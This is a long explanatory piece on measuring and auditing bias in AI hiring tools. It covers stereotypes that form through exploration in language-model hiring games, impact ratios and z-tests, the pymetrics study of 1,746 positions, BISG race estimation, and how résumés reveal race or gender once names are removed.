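Weights learned from text also affect more employers than weights learned from one employer's records. If one firm's managers favour a rowing club, the effect stays in that firm. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compares models from ten providers and reports correlated biases, which it attributes to shared training data and similar tuning methods. It estimates "systemic exclusion" rates of 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. If one model marks an applicant down for a hobby, the applicant may therefore do no better at a company that uses another provider's model.

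### A learner that stops exploring

A decision-maker can also create a difference between identical groups without biased text or ratings if it learns from the results of its own choices and settles on a preference too early.

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, first showed this with a simulation. A simulated player chooses a helper from one of four groups 40 times, and learns each time whether the person helped. Members of every group help 90% of the time, but the player's estimate for each group starts at 50%. If the first helper comes from the red group and helps, the estimate for red rises to 67%, and after a second success to 75%. The estimates for the other groups stay at 50% because the player hasn't chosen anyone from them.

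The player uses Thompson sampling. For each group, it draws a random value from the range of success rates that its experience makes plausible, then picks the group with the highest draw. Red now tends to get the highest draw, so the player picks red again, and red usually succeeds again. Over 50 simulated games, the player typically ended up favouring one group and underestimating the rest. The favourite depended on luck in the first few rounds. The strategy works well for collecting help, which is the player's goal, and accurate beliefs about the neglected groups would bring it no extra reward.

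The researchers then had people play, picking helpers for a small business from four fictional groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki) and earning a cent for each success. In the larger of two online experiments, with 2,005 participants in four conditions, those who chose freely picked their favourite group about 20 times and their least favourite about 6 times. (The published averages for the four groups add up to 44 rather than 40, so they must be approximate.) These participants guessed that their favourite group would help 84 times in 100 tries and their least favourite 52 times, but the true figure was 90 for both.

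Part of that gap is an artefact. Participants whom the program assigned to meet each group exactly 10 times also gave uneven guesses, from 90 down to 68, presumably because each person's groups were ranked from best to worst before averaging, which turns ordinary guessing errors into a downward trend. A fairer measure is the standard deviation of each person's four guesses, which was 12.9 points for free choosers and 8.8 for assigned participants. In the first experiment, which had about 50 people in each of these conditions, the figures were 18.0 and 6.6. The effect is real, but the bigger study suggests it is moderate.

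Other participants only watched a sequence of choices and results copied from someone who had chosen freely. Their guesses varied even more, with a standard deviation of 14.3. The lopsided sample itself seems to mislead people, whether or not they chose it. This matters for hiring because recruiters and models often work from records that came from someone else's choices.

### The same game with language models

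A later human experiment, *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, introduced a hiring version of the game. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave this version to language models in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. The model acts as a consultant to the mayor of a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, it sees a vacancy and one applicant from each of the four groups, recommends one, and learns whether the hire succeeded. The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant has a 90% chance of succeeding at every job.

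The researchers measured how concentrated each group was in particular classes of job. Their stratification index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes, and 2 if each group holds only one class of job. Even random hiring scores above 0, because 40 hires never divide perfectly. They ran the game 30 times for each model and type of prompt.

| Who hired | Stratification index |
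|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, asked to reason first | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked for an answer only | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Within each model family, newer and larger models separated the groups more. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku, which scored near the level of random hiring. This trend is the opposite of the one on ordinary bias tests made up of single questions, where newer models usually do better. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently.

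The models were reacting to what happened early in each game. Wu and colleagues found that the pairing of groups and jobs varied between runs about as much for the models as for human players. If the invented names had carried some association from the training text, the same group should have landed in the same jobs each time. Tech Brew describes a model that learned its hire had failed as a doctor, a purely random event, and then avoided that whole group for medical jobs and hired its members as janitors.

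The game does make this easy. Its instructions say that jobs may require different kinds of skills, and only the group name distinguishes one applicant from another, so a player looking for a pattern can only use the group name. A 90% success rate also gives the player little reason to try anyone new. When the researchers cut the rate to 10% for everyone, the models explored more and separated the groups less. The score for Llama 4 Maverick, which was asked to reason first, fell to 0.31. But with success rates that GPT-4o itself gave as realistic for each job, GPT-4o still scored 0.60 to 0.82, depending on the prompt.

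Real applications contain more than a group label, so a second task tested the effect of adding other details. The models placed refugees from four small ethnic groups in Canadian cities. Adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, although it stayed at around 0.6 for Gemini and Claude. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape, which have no bearing on where someone would thrive, lowered it by 0.42. The models may have attributed some of the random successes to blue hair or a triangular tattoo, which would mean that an irrelevant property gained weight in the same way a group name had.

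A model can develop a stereotype in this way only if it receives feedback, so one that scores each résumé separately, with no memory of earlier hires, can't. The risk comes from tools that adapt to recruiters' responses or retrain on the people they helped to select, and from AI agents that keep notes from one vacancy to the next. A bonus for variety helped more than telling the models to be fair, and brought almost all of them below the level of random assignment.

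An employer would have trouble noticing the problem from how well its hires perform. In the hiring game, about 36 of the 40 hires succeed no matter how unevenly the consultant treats the groups. The people who would have done equally well in the other jobs never get the chance, so the next model has no record of their success to learn from.

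## Measure outcomes position by position

An employer can count which applicants its tool recommended, even though the performance of its hires can't show how the tool treated everyone else. Counting recommendations is a sensible place to start an audit because it doesn't require access to the model. The auditor needs to know only which position each applicant applied for, which group they belong to and whether the tool recommended them.

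### The impact ratio and the z-test

The impact ratio, r, compares a group's selection rate, s, with that of the most selected group:

r = s(group) / s(most selected group)

US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines. Auditors can still use 0.8 as a benchmark even if the guidelines are withdrawn, because calculating the ratio doesn't depend on the law.

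With few applicants, a low ratio can be luck. The usual check is a pooled two-proportion z-test. For two groups with selection rates s₁ and s₂ and with n₁ and n₂ applicants:

p̂ = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

p̂ is the selection rate of both groups combined, and the denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if the tool treated both groups alike. When z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues count a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is significant.

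The two tests often disagree. If a tool recommends 50% of 10,000 white applicants and 45% of 10,000 Black applicants, z is about 7, so the gap is very unlikely to be luck. But the ratio is 0.9, so the position passes the ratio test even though the gap amounts to 500 people. If a tool instead recommends 13 of 25 white applicants and 1 of 5 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.38, which fails, but z is only 1.3, so the gap could be luck. The z-test is unreliable with so few people, and Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly, is a better choice.

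The ratio also depends on the cutoff. Suppose two groups' scores have the same bell-shaped spread, but one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. With the cutoff at the higher group's average, the tool selects 50% of that group and 42% of the other, a ratio of 0.84. If the employer raises the cutoff by one standard deviation, the tool selects 16% and 11.5%, and the ratio falls to 0.73. An auditor should therefore use the cutoff that the employer applies. For example, a pymetrics client that interviews only applicants marked "highly recommend" needs its own calculation.

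### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio | z (Black minus white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 for white applicants | 2.9 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 for Black applicants | −2.9 |
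| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

For the finance job, p̂ is 80/200 = 0.4, so z = −0.20 / √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.02) ≈ −2.9.

The pooled figures show no racial disparity, but the figures for each job do. The warehouse model's preference for Black applicants does not help a Black applicant for the finance job, and it disadvantages white applicants for the warehouse job.

Pooling can also create a gap where there isn't one. Suppose one job has an acceptance rate of 80% for every group and another has a rate of 20%. If 80 of 100 white applicants but only 20 of 100 Black applicants apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the pooled acceptance rates are 68% and 32%. The ratio is 0.47, although both groups have the same acceptance rate within each job.

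Testing each position separately means working with smaller samples. If the finance job had only 30 applicants from each group, with the same rates of 30% and 50%, z would be −1.6 and the position would pass. A gap of this size becomes significant at about 47 applicants per group. When an employer has many small offices hiring for the same role, an auditor can calculate the gap within each office and then combine the gaps, instead of merging the applicants. Four offices with 30 applicants from each group and the same gap would together give a z of −3.2. This works only when the gaps favor the same group, since opposite gaps, like those in a warehouse job and a finance job, would cancel out again.

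### What happened at 1,746 positions

Bommasani and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, using pymetrics records from December 2018 to December 2022. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The models used only gameplay data, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before an employer uses it. In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the training constrained them to avoid adverse impact.

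With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 0.90, comfortably above the threshold, and pymetrics' own researchers had earlier reached the same conclusion from pooled data. (The paper also prints a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, but this is an average across positions.)

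Testing each position separately gives a different result. The researchers tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race, which left 772 positions for Black applicants and slightly different numbers for the other groups. In the table, a "flagged" position has adverse impact against the group named at the top of the column.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
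| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Flagged before correction | 136 | 75 | 46 | 17 |
| Flagged after correction | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Applications to flagged positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) | 2,081 (1.56%) | 5,232 (0.82%) |
| Applicants to at least one flagged position | 36,921 (30.70%) | 105,118 (18.53%) | 2,063 (2.03%) | 5,232 (1.09%) |
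| Missing recommendations | 11,513 | 29,320 | 647 | 1,519 |

The last row shows how many more of the group's applications the models would have recommended if, at each flagged position, they had selected the group at the same rate as the most selected group.

The percentages of positions, applications and applicants are easy to mix up. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) and Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) both give 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications. The shares of applicants are higher because someone who applies for several jobs is counted if even one of those positions is flagged. None of these percentages is the share of people a model wrongly rejected, since many applicants to flagged positions got a recommendation and others would have failed anyway.

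The correction in the table deals with false alarms. If a tool treated everyone alike, 772 tests at the 5% level would still produce roughly 39 significant gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction ranks positions by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. With 100 positions, the limit is 0.0005 for the smallest p-value, 0.001 for the second smallest, and so on in equal steps. The last position in the ranking that meets its limit counts as significant, and so do all the positions before it. The invented finance job has a p-value of 0.0039. If seven other positions had smaller p-values, it would remain significant, because the limit for eighth place is 0.004. If it were the only unusual result out of 100, it would no longer be significant.

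The correction is meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the remaining positions, or around four of the 82. The uncorrected figure of 136 still matters to an employer because, as the researchers point out, the EEOC could investigate a single position regardless of how many others someone had tested.

The remaining source of error is that the comparison group at each position is whichever group had the highest rate, which depends partly on chance. This makes the gaps look somewhat larger and more significant than they are. It may also explain part of the high percentages for race and sex combined, because the highest of eight rates tends to be further above the rest than the highest of four. In that analysis, 43.84% of applications from Black women and 35.43% of those from Black men went to positions with adverse impact against their own group. For sex alone, only 17 positions were flagged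 for women and one for men.

### Large gaps in a minority of positions

The pooled figures looked acceptable because selecting too many people from a group for some jobs offset selecting too few for others. In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana describes a model that selects too many people from a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, and calls this "roughly the pattern we found".

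Judging by the published numbers, the pooled test probably missed the problem mostly because the 82 flagged positions received only about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. At those positions, 11,513 missing recommendations out of 39,986 applications make an average gap of 29 percentage points. Spread over all of Black applicants' applications, the gap shrinks to 7.45 points. With a top selection rate of 58.3%, the four-fifths rule tolerates a gap of 11.7 points, so the pooled test would have missed the problem even if no position had favoured Black applicants. Some cancelling out probably occurred as well, but only four positions had adverse impact against white applicants. An auditor should expect pooling to hide a large gap at a few employers even when the vendor's other models are fine.

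The gaps are also concentrated in a minority of positions. Of the positions flagged for Black applicants, about 19 (23.3%) account for 80% of the affected applications. Gaps reach statistical significance more easily in positions with many applicants, so these positions are more likely to be flagged. But a faulty model also affects the most people in these positions.

Averages across an occupation can hide failures in individual positions. In computer and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants is 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, yet 8 of the 48 positions tested fail after correction. Architecture and engineering is the only occupation with averages below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, based on only 8 and 10 positions respectively.

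### The vendor's own audit

Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*), and Marketplace couldn't reach pymetrics (*AI hiring tools can be biased new study finds*). The company deserves some credit for voluntarily sharing the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings.

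The closest thing to a defence is an audit from July 2025, before the study came out. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* summarises the audit for employers and concludes that the assessments are fair. BABL AI, an outside firm, checked tests that Harver had run on 2024 applicants to satisfy New York City's audit law. Black applicants had the highest selection rate, 59.0%, compared with 57.1% for white, 54.2% for Hispanic and 53.9% for Asian applicants. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest was 0.91.

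That is a change from the earlier data, in which Black applicants had the lowest rate of the four groups. The models may have improved, or the change may come from a different mix of employers and applicants. But all the ratios in the audit are pooled, so they can't show whether particular positions still have large gaps. BABL AI states that it did not certify the model as "bias-free". An employer considering such a tool should ask the vendor for the selection rates at its own positions and the number of applicants behind each rate.

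Models built to avoid adverse impact went on to produce it, perhaps because the people who applied for a particular job played differently from the people used to test the model. A vendor has to test a model before anyone has applied through it, so it uses earlier players whose race it knows. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers could not see how pymetrics developed its models.

### What a gap leaves unexplained

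If a pymetrics model recommends Black and white applicants for the same position at rates that differ by more than chance would explain, some combination of gameplay features must differ between the groups and affect the recommendation. That combination is a proxy under the working definition used here. But the study can't identify which game or feature is involved, so the employer can't learn from it what to change.

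In the interview with Smith, Bana guesses that behaviour in the games is a proxy for race, but stresses that the study contains no causal evidence. One game measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons, and Bana mentions a friend's remark that risk aversion looks very different for someone at the poverty line than for someone who has never missed a meal. Bana also suspects that the employees used as positive examples were not very diverse, but the researchers had no data on them. Dan Jurafsky, another of the researchers, told Stanford University that "we don't know what is causing these disparities".

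The gap might also arise before applicants play the games. If an employer finds its white applicants at a few selective universities and its Black applicants at a general careers fair, the two groups may differ in ways that Black and white people in the wider population do not. The employer would still need to explain the result, but changing the model might be the wrong remedy.

The study also doesn't show whether a high score predicts good work. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well anyone performed, so they can't say whether a model with a large gap was selecting useful abilities. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare. This requires some extra interviews but supplies the data missing from the employer's records.

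Many of these jobs were probably not subject to American law. Only 16% of applicants reported living in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. For a position in London or Mumbai, the four-fifths rule is just a way to measure the gap, and American racial categories may fit the applicants badly.

### Repeated rejection by one vendor

Testing each position separately can miss a different harm, in which the same person gets no recommendation anywhere they apply. Bommasani and colleagues found that this happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and to 4% of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten, or only about 20 people.

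The researchers compared this with what would happen if each position decided independently. As a rough guide, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four and 0.02% from all ten.

The outcomes are linked because pymetrics stores a person's gameplay and uses it again for any application in the next 330 days, and 12 of the games are the same for every position. An applicant to two companies that use pymetrics gets the same score from both only if they use the same model, although Lichtenberg writes that such an applicant is getting "the same score, twice". The researchers found 42 models that more than one employer used, but very few people had applied to two employers with the same model. Usually, different models scored the same gameplay, and they often reached the same answer.

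The researchers also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, and got usable results for 939 people. Each of them would have been recommended by at least 52 models, but people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. When the researchers included only models that shared applicants with the ones a person had actually faced, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

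Repeated rejection can be fair. Someone who lacks a skill that all the jobs require should fail repeatedly, even if the employers all use different software. The researchers cite a large field experiment, in which rejections looked independent, as a sign that the single vendor is responsible. But the experimenters wrote the résumés to be about equally appealing, so there was little difference in ability that could cause repeated rejections. The researchers' own study does show that applying to several employers with the same vendor gives a person fewer separate chances than it seems to, but it can't show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

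### Applicants whose race is missing

All of these results rest on a minority of applicants, because about 60% gave no race. Employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for it, so not all of these applicants declined to answer. In the 2025 audit, race was unknown for 67% of applicants (317,513 of 474,711).

Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact, because they couldn't test positions with too little data or count affected people who gave no race. They are surely right about the number of positions and people affected. But the percentages could be too high or too low, because the untested positions may have more or less adverse impact than the rest.

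Missing answers distort the ratio most when they are related to the outcome. Suppose a tool recommends 40 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants, a ratio of 0.8. Half of the white applicants report their race, whatever their result. Among Black applicants, 60% of those recommended report it, but only 40% of the rest do. The auditor then sees 24 recommendations among 48 Black applicants and 25 among 50 white applicants, and calculates a ratio of 1.0. This could easily happen if the form comes at the end of the assessment, where people who think they did badly may skip it. pymetrics collects this information on an exit screen. It is safer to ask before the assessment and to keep the answers from the model and the recruiters.

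If an auditor has names and addresses, another option is to estimate race from them. The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for health data. It takes census figures on the race of people with a given surname and adjusts them for the neighbourhood:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

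The symbol ∝ means that the auditor rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname is unrelated to where people live.

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white (ignoring other groups), and the applicant's neighbourhood contains four times as large a share of all Black Americans as of all white Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is then 0.4 × 4 / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1), or 73%. For someone with the same surname in a neighbourhood where that ratio is reversed, the probability is 14%.

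BISG tends to work better for Hispanic and Asian Americans, whose surnames are often distinctive, than for Black Americans, who share many surnames with white Americans. For Black applicants it relies heavily on the address, so it often misclassifies those who live in mostly white areas. It can also misclassify people who took a spouse's surname, and American census tables are of little use for applicants in other countries. pymetrics gave the researchers no names, so they could not have used BISG.

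Even random errors in race labels make a real gap look smaller. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of white applicants and 37.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If 80% of the people the auditor labels Black are Black, and 90% of those labelled white are white, the labelled groups have rates of 40% and 48.75%. The ratio rises to 0.82, and the position passes only because of the labelling errors.

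Auditors can use the probabilities as weights instead of sorting people into groups. The applicant in the first neighbourhood then counts 73% toward the rate for Black applicants and 27% toward the rate for white applicants. But because the same result counts toward both rates, the weighted rates will miss any difference in how the tool treats Black and white applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood.

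The errors can also exaggerate a gap, especially if the hiring model uses addresses too. Suppose a résumé model gives low scores to everyone from certain mostly Black neighbourhoods, whatever their race. BISG will tend to label white residents of those neighbourhoods as Black and Black applicants from elsewhere as white. The estimated racial gap will be close to the full penalty for living in those neighbourhoods, although many Black applicants never faced that penalty and some white applicants did.

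## Test whether the remaining details reveal the group

An employer may respond to a gap in selection rates by saying that its tool never saw anyone's race or sex. An auditor with the applications can check how much that matters by trying to predict each applicant's group from the remaining details. Recoverability is the accuracy of that prediction. In the club example, R² was the share of the managers' bias that returned, and the recoverability test shows how large that share can get with real applications.

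### How the test works

The auditor starts with applications from people who have reported their race or sex, and removes names, email addresses, profile links and anything else the employer's anonymisation would remove. The auditor then trains a classifier on most of the applications to predict the protected attribute from the remaining details, and tests it only on the others, because a classifier can memorise its training examples. All applications from one person must go on the same side of the split, or the classifier may recognise the person instead of the group. The auditor can also skip the training and prompt a language model to predict the attribute.

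When the classifier produces a score, the usual measure is AUC (area under the curve). If a higher score means the applicant is more likely to be a woman, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman's held-out application scores higher than a randomly chosen man's. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

F1 suits a predictor that simply names a group. It combines precision, the share of "Malay" guesses that are right, with recall, the share of Malay applicants whom the predictor labels Malay:

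F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If there are 100 Malay applicants, and the predictor labels 80 applicants "Malay" and is right about 60 of them, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all groups. With four groups of equal size, a useless predictor that always predicts "Chinese" has an F1 of 0.4 for that group and 0 for the other three, so its macro-F1 is only 0.10.

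The last step is ablation, which means removing one kind of detail and running the test again to see how far the score falls. The order of removal matters. If languages and volunteering each reveal ethnicity, removing only one may not lower the score because the other still reveals it. So the auditor should also test each kind of detail by itself.

### What a failed prediction would rule out

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) proved a link between recoverability and the four-fifths rule. Their proof treats every hiring decision as a guess about the applicant's group, with "majority" as the guess for everyone the tool recommends and "minority" for everyone else. In the invented finance job, where the tool recommended 50% of white and 30% of Black applicants, this guess is wrong for 50% of the white applicants and 30% of the Black applicants.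 The average of the two, called the balanced error rate, is 40%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Now suppose a tool recommends a share β of the minority and fails the four-fifths rule. It must recommend at least β/0.8, or 1.25β, of the majority, so the balanced error of the guess is at most

(β + 1 − 1.25β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8

If the best possible predictor of group membership has an error rate above this limit, any decision rule that uses the same features and recommends a share β of the minority will pass the four-fifths rule. For β = 30%, the limit is 46.25%.

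Few employers could pass this test, because a predictor only slightly better than chance is enough to fail them. The limit also moves towards 50% as the employer becomes more selective. A tool that recommends 1% of men and no women has an impact ratio of 0 and a balanced error of 49.5%. A high balanced error therefore doesn't rule out disparate impact, as *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) points out. Nobody knows what the best possible predictor would be, and Feldman and colleagues found that better classifiers make the test more sensitive, so an auditor who fails to predict the group with one weak classifier has shown very little.

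### Real résumés with the names removed

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, ran the test on 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms. Men and women often apply for different jobs, which would make gender too easy to predict. The researchers therefore paired each man, where possible, with a woman who had the same type of degree and field of study, similar skills, and experience within two years of his. That left 348,000 résumés.

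| Removed from the résumés | Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 |
| Names, emails and links | Word frequencies | 0.78 |
| Also words like "waitress" and "fraternity" | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| The same as above | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most telling features | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most telling features | BigBird | 0.54 |

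BigBird, a language model for long documents, found clues that the simpler classifier had missed. If the classifier's scores follow a bell curve in each group, an AUC of 0.82 corresponds to an R² of about 0.3. A hiring model trained on the managers' biased ratings would then recover roughly 3 of the 10 points, even without names and hobbies. This conversion is rough, and a current language model would presumably find more clues than BigBird did.

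Removing the hobbies made almost no difference, because clues to the applicant's gender were spread over the whole document. "Ballet", "Wellesley" and even "collaboratively" suggested a woman, while "married" suggested a man. In an interview, Emory Goizueta Business School's *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race from Resumes* (2024), Parasurama adds that mentions of parenthood were among the best predictors of a male applicant, and that women were much less likely to give their address.

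The bottom two rows of the table overstate how well removing features hides the group. Parasurama and Sedoc removed the features only from the test résumés and didn't retrain BigBird, so it still relied on features that were no longer there. A classifier trained on the stripped résumés would have learned to use what remained. Once the removals lowered the AUC below about 0.7, a screening model also became worse at predicting which applicants the firms had called back. Some of that loss might be welcome if the firms' callbacks were biased.

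### Four lines on a Singapore résumé

Tan and colleagues tested a much smaller set of details. They collected 100 Singapore job descriptions and had a language model write one résumé for each. They made 40 versions of every résumé, five for each combination of four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian) and two genders. The 4,000 versions differ from the base résumés only in a final section with four lines for languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies.

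The language models given the task of guessing the applicant's group from these résumés were nearly always right. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. For one of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers removed the lines one at a time, starting with hobbies:

| Lines left on the résumé | Ethnicity F1 | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |
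| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

The languages line alone is enough to identify ethnicity. It does not indicate gender, which the model predicted by combining the other three lines. The final ethnicity score of 0.130 is close to the 0.10 of a predictor that always gives the same answer.

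The table can't show whether deleting the languages line alone hides an applicant's ethnicity, because the researchers removed it last, after the mosque volunteering and the Indian dance. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested the remaining details with 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, all of which list English as the only language. The résumés differed in their descriptions of community work, activities and interests, which pointed to an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese applicant. Nine language models named the intended group 75.7% of the time on average, although they were free to answer "cannot determine". They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues the success rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% depending on the model. An employer can't remove clues scattered through sentences with a simple rule, as it could a languages field.

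People can read these clues too. Tan and colleagues showed five résumés each to 32 working professionals in Singapore and revealed the four lines one by one, with languages last. At the start, 87.5% of the answers about ethnicity were "cannot determine". With all four lines visible, that fell to 3.8%, and nobody mistook one ethnicity for another. Gender was harder, with 22.5% of answers still undecided at the end. The reported F1 of 0.96 for gender must exclude those answers, since counting them as misses would keep it below 0.9. Although all but three participants were Chinese, they recognised Chinese markers no better than the other markers.

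### Whom the models preferred

Tan and colleagues had the 18 models assess these résumés for the jobs, both in pairs and by score. In the direct comparison, the models compared each version containing the extra section with the base résumé, once in each order. A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so a model that ignores the section gives every group a win rate of 0.5. In the shortlist setting, the researchers recorded how often each group reached the top score among the 41 résumés for a job.

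Chinese men ranked first overall in both settings. Chinese and Caucasian applicants generally ranked above Indian and Malay applicants, with Indian applicants last in the direct comparison and Malay women last in the shortlist setting. Agreement between the models' rankings was moderate to strong. The effect of gender was smaller and less consistent. Men ranked above women of the same ethnicity throughout the shortlist setting, but in the direct comparison Indian and Malay women ranked above men of the same ethnicity.

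On average across the models, the best and worst groups differed by 6.5 percentage points in win rate and by 6.3 points in how often they reached the top score. Most groups' average scores were within about 2% of the model's overall average. Such small differences matter only when an employer picks only candidates from the very top of the list, as in this shortlist.

When the researchers asked the models to give two or three sentences of reasons before answering, the average gap rose to 7.2 points in both settings, but the models split almost evenly. In the direct comparison, the gap shrank for nine models and grew for nine, and in the shortlist setting it shrank for eight and grew for ten. This is weak evidence that explanations increase bias, and fairly good evidence that an employer can't rely on them to reduce it.

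### Other explanations for the ranking

The researchers chose stereotyped markers to make the signal unmistakable. A real applicant's group is rarely so obvious, which is probably why hobbies helped so much in Singapore and hardly at all in the American résumés. The gaps therefore show how models react to strong signals, not how much discrimination occurs in actual hiring.

The base résumé is also an awkward baseline because it has no extra section. Résumés for every ethnic group beat it on average, with an overall win rate of about 0.6. Tan and colleagues count the distance from 0.5 as a departure from the ideal, but much of it may reflect a preference for fuller résumés. The differences between groups are more informative, since all of those résumés have the section.

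One problem with those differences is that some of the markers may signal ability. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a robotics club could suggest technical interest, but they don't discuss a more systematic difference in their published lists of markers. Seven of the ten activities assigned to Chinese applicants come with a leadership title or rank, such as captain, president or patrol leader, compared with three of the ten for Caucasian applicants, one of the ten for Indian applicants and none for Malay applicants. The models ranked the groups in nearly the same order. A human recruiter who didn't know the applicants' ethnicity might also prefer the captain of the basketball team to an ordinary member of the sepak takraw team.

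The researchers answer the skill objection mainly by pointing out that the ranking was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. This doesn't answer the objection for the titles, because leadership looks good in any job. A smaller experiment, covering 98 of the jobs, gives better evidence. The researchers gave four models résumés that differed from the base only in a languages line, and the Chinese version had the highest win rate with all four. The gap between the best and worst languages was 13.3 percentage points for GPT-5-mini but only 0.8 points for Mistral Small. The number of languages alone doesn't explain the result, since the Caucasian versions list two besides English and most of the Chinese versions list only Mandarin.

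The evidence is good that some models respond to the languages line, but much weaker that ethnicity explains the whole ranking. Even the languages result may not reflect ethnic bias, because a model might treat Mandarin as a useful skill in Singapore although none of the advertisements asked for it.

### Résumés that a language model wrote

A résumé can also reveal a group through clues the applicant never put there. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) combined each of 30 anonymous questionnaires from a German job-matching company with 40 names, half male and half female, half German and half Turkish. Language models wrote a German résumé for each of the 1,200 combinations. Since every name appeared with every questionnaire, any systematic difference between the men's and women's résumés had to come from how the models responded to the names.

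The researchers then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. German marks gender in many nouns, so they changed "Beraterin" (a female consultant) to "Berater", and merged "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" (a male and a female specialist) into one term. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could still identify which résumés originally had a woman's name. On questionnaires not used in training, its AUC averaged over 30 random splits was 0.900 for résumés by ChatGPT, 0.915 for Gemini and 0.754 for a mid-sized version of the open model Qwen 3.

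Most of this came from a few words. The models tended to describe women with "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist that German speakers often choose to be inclusive. For men, ChatGPT more often used "Fachmann" and Gemini more often used "Profi". Merging "Fachmann" with "Fachfrau" couldn't hide this difference, because the women were mostly described as "Fachkraft". An employer could merge all these words and rerun the test, but it would have to find them first, and they will differ between languages.

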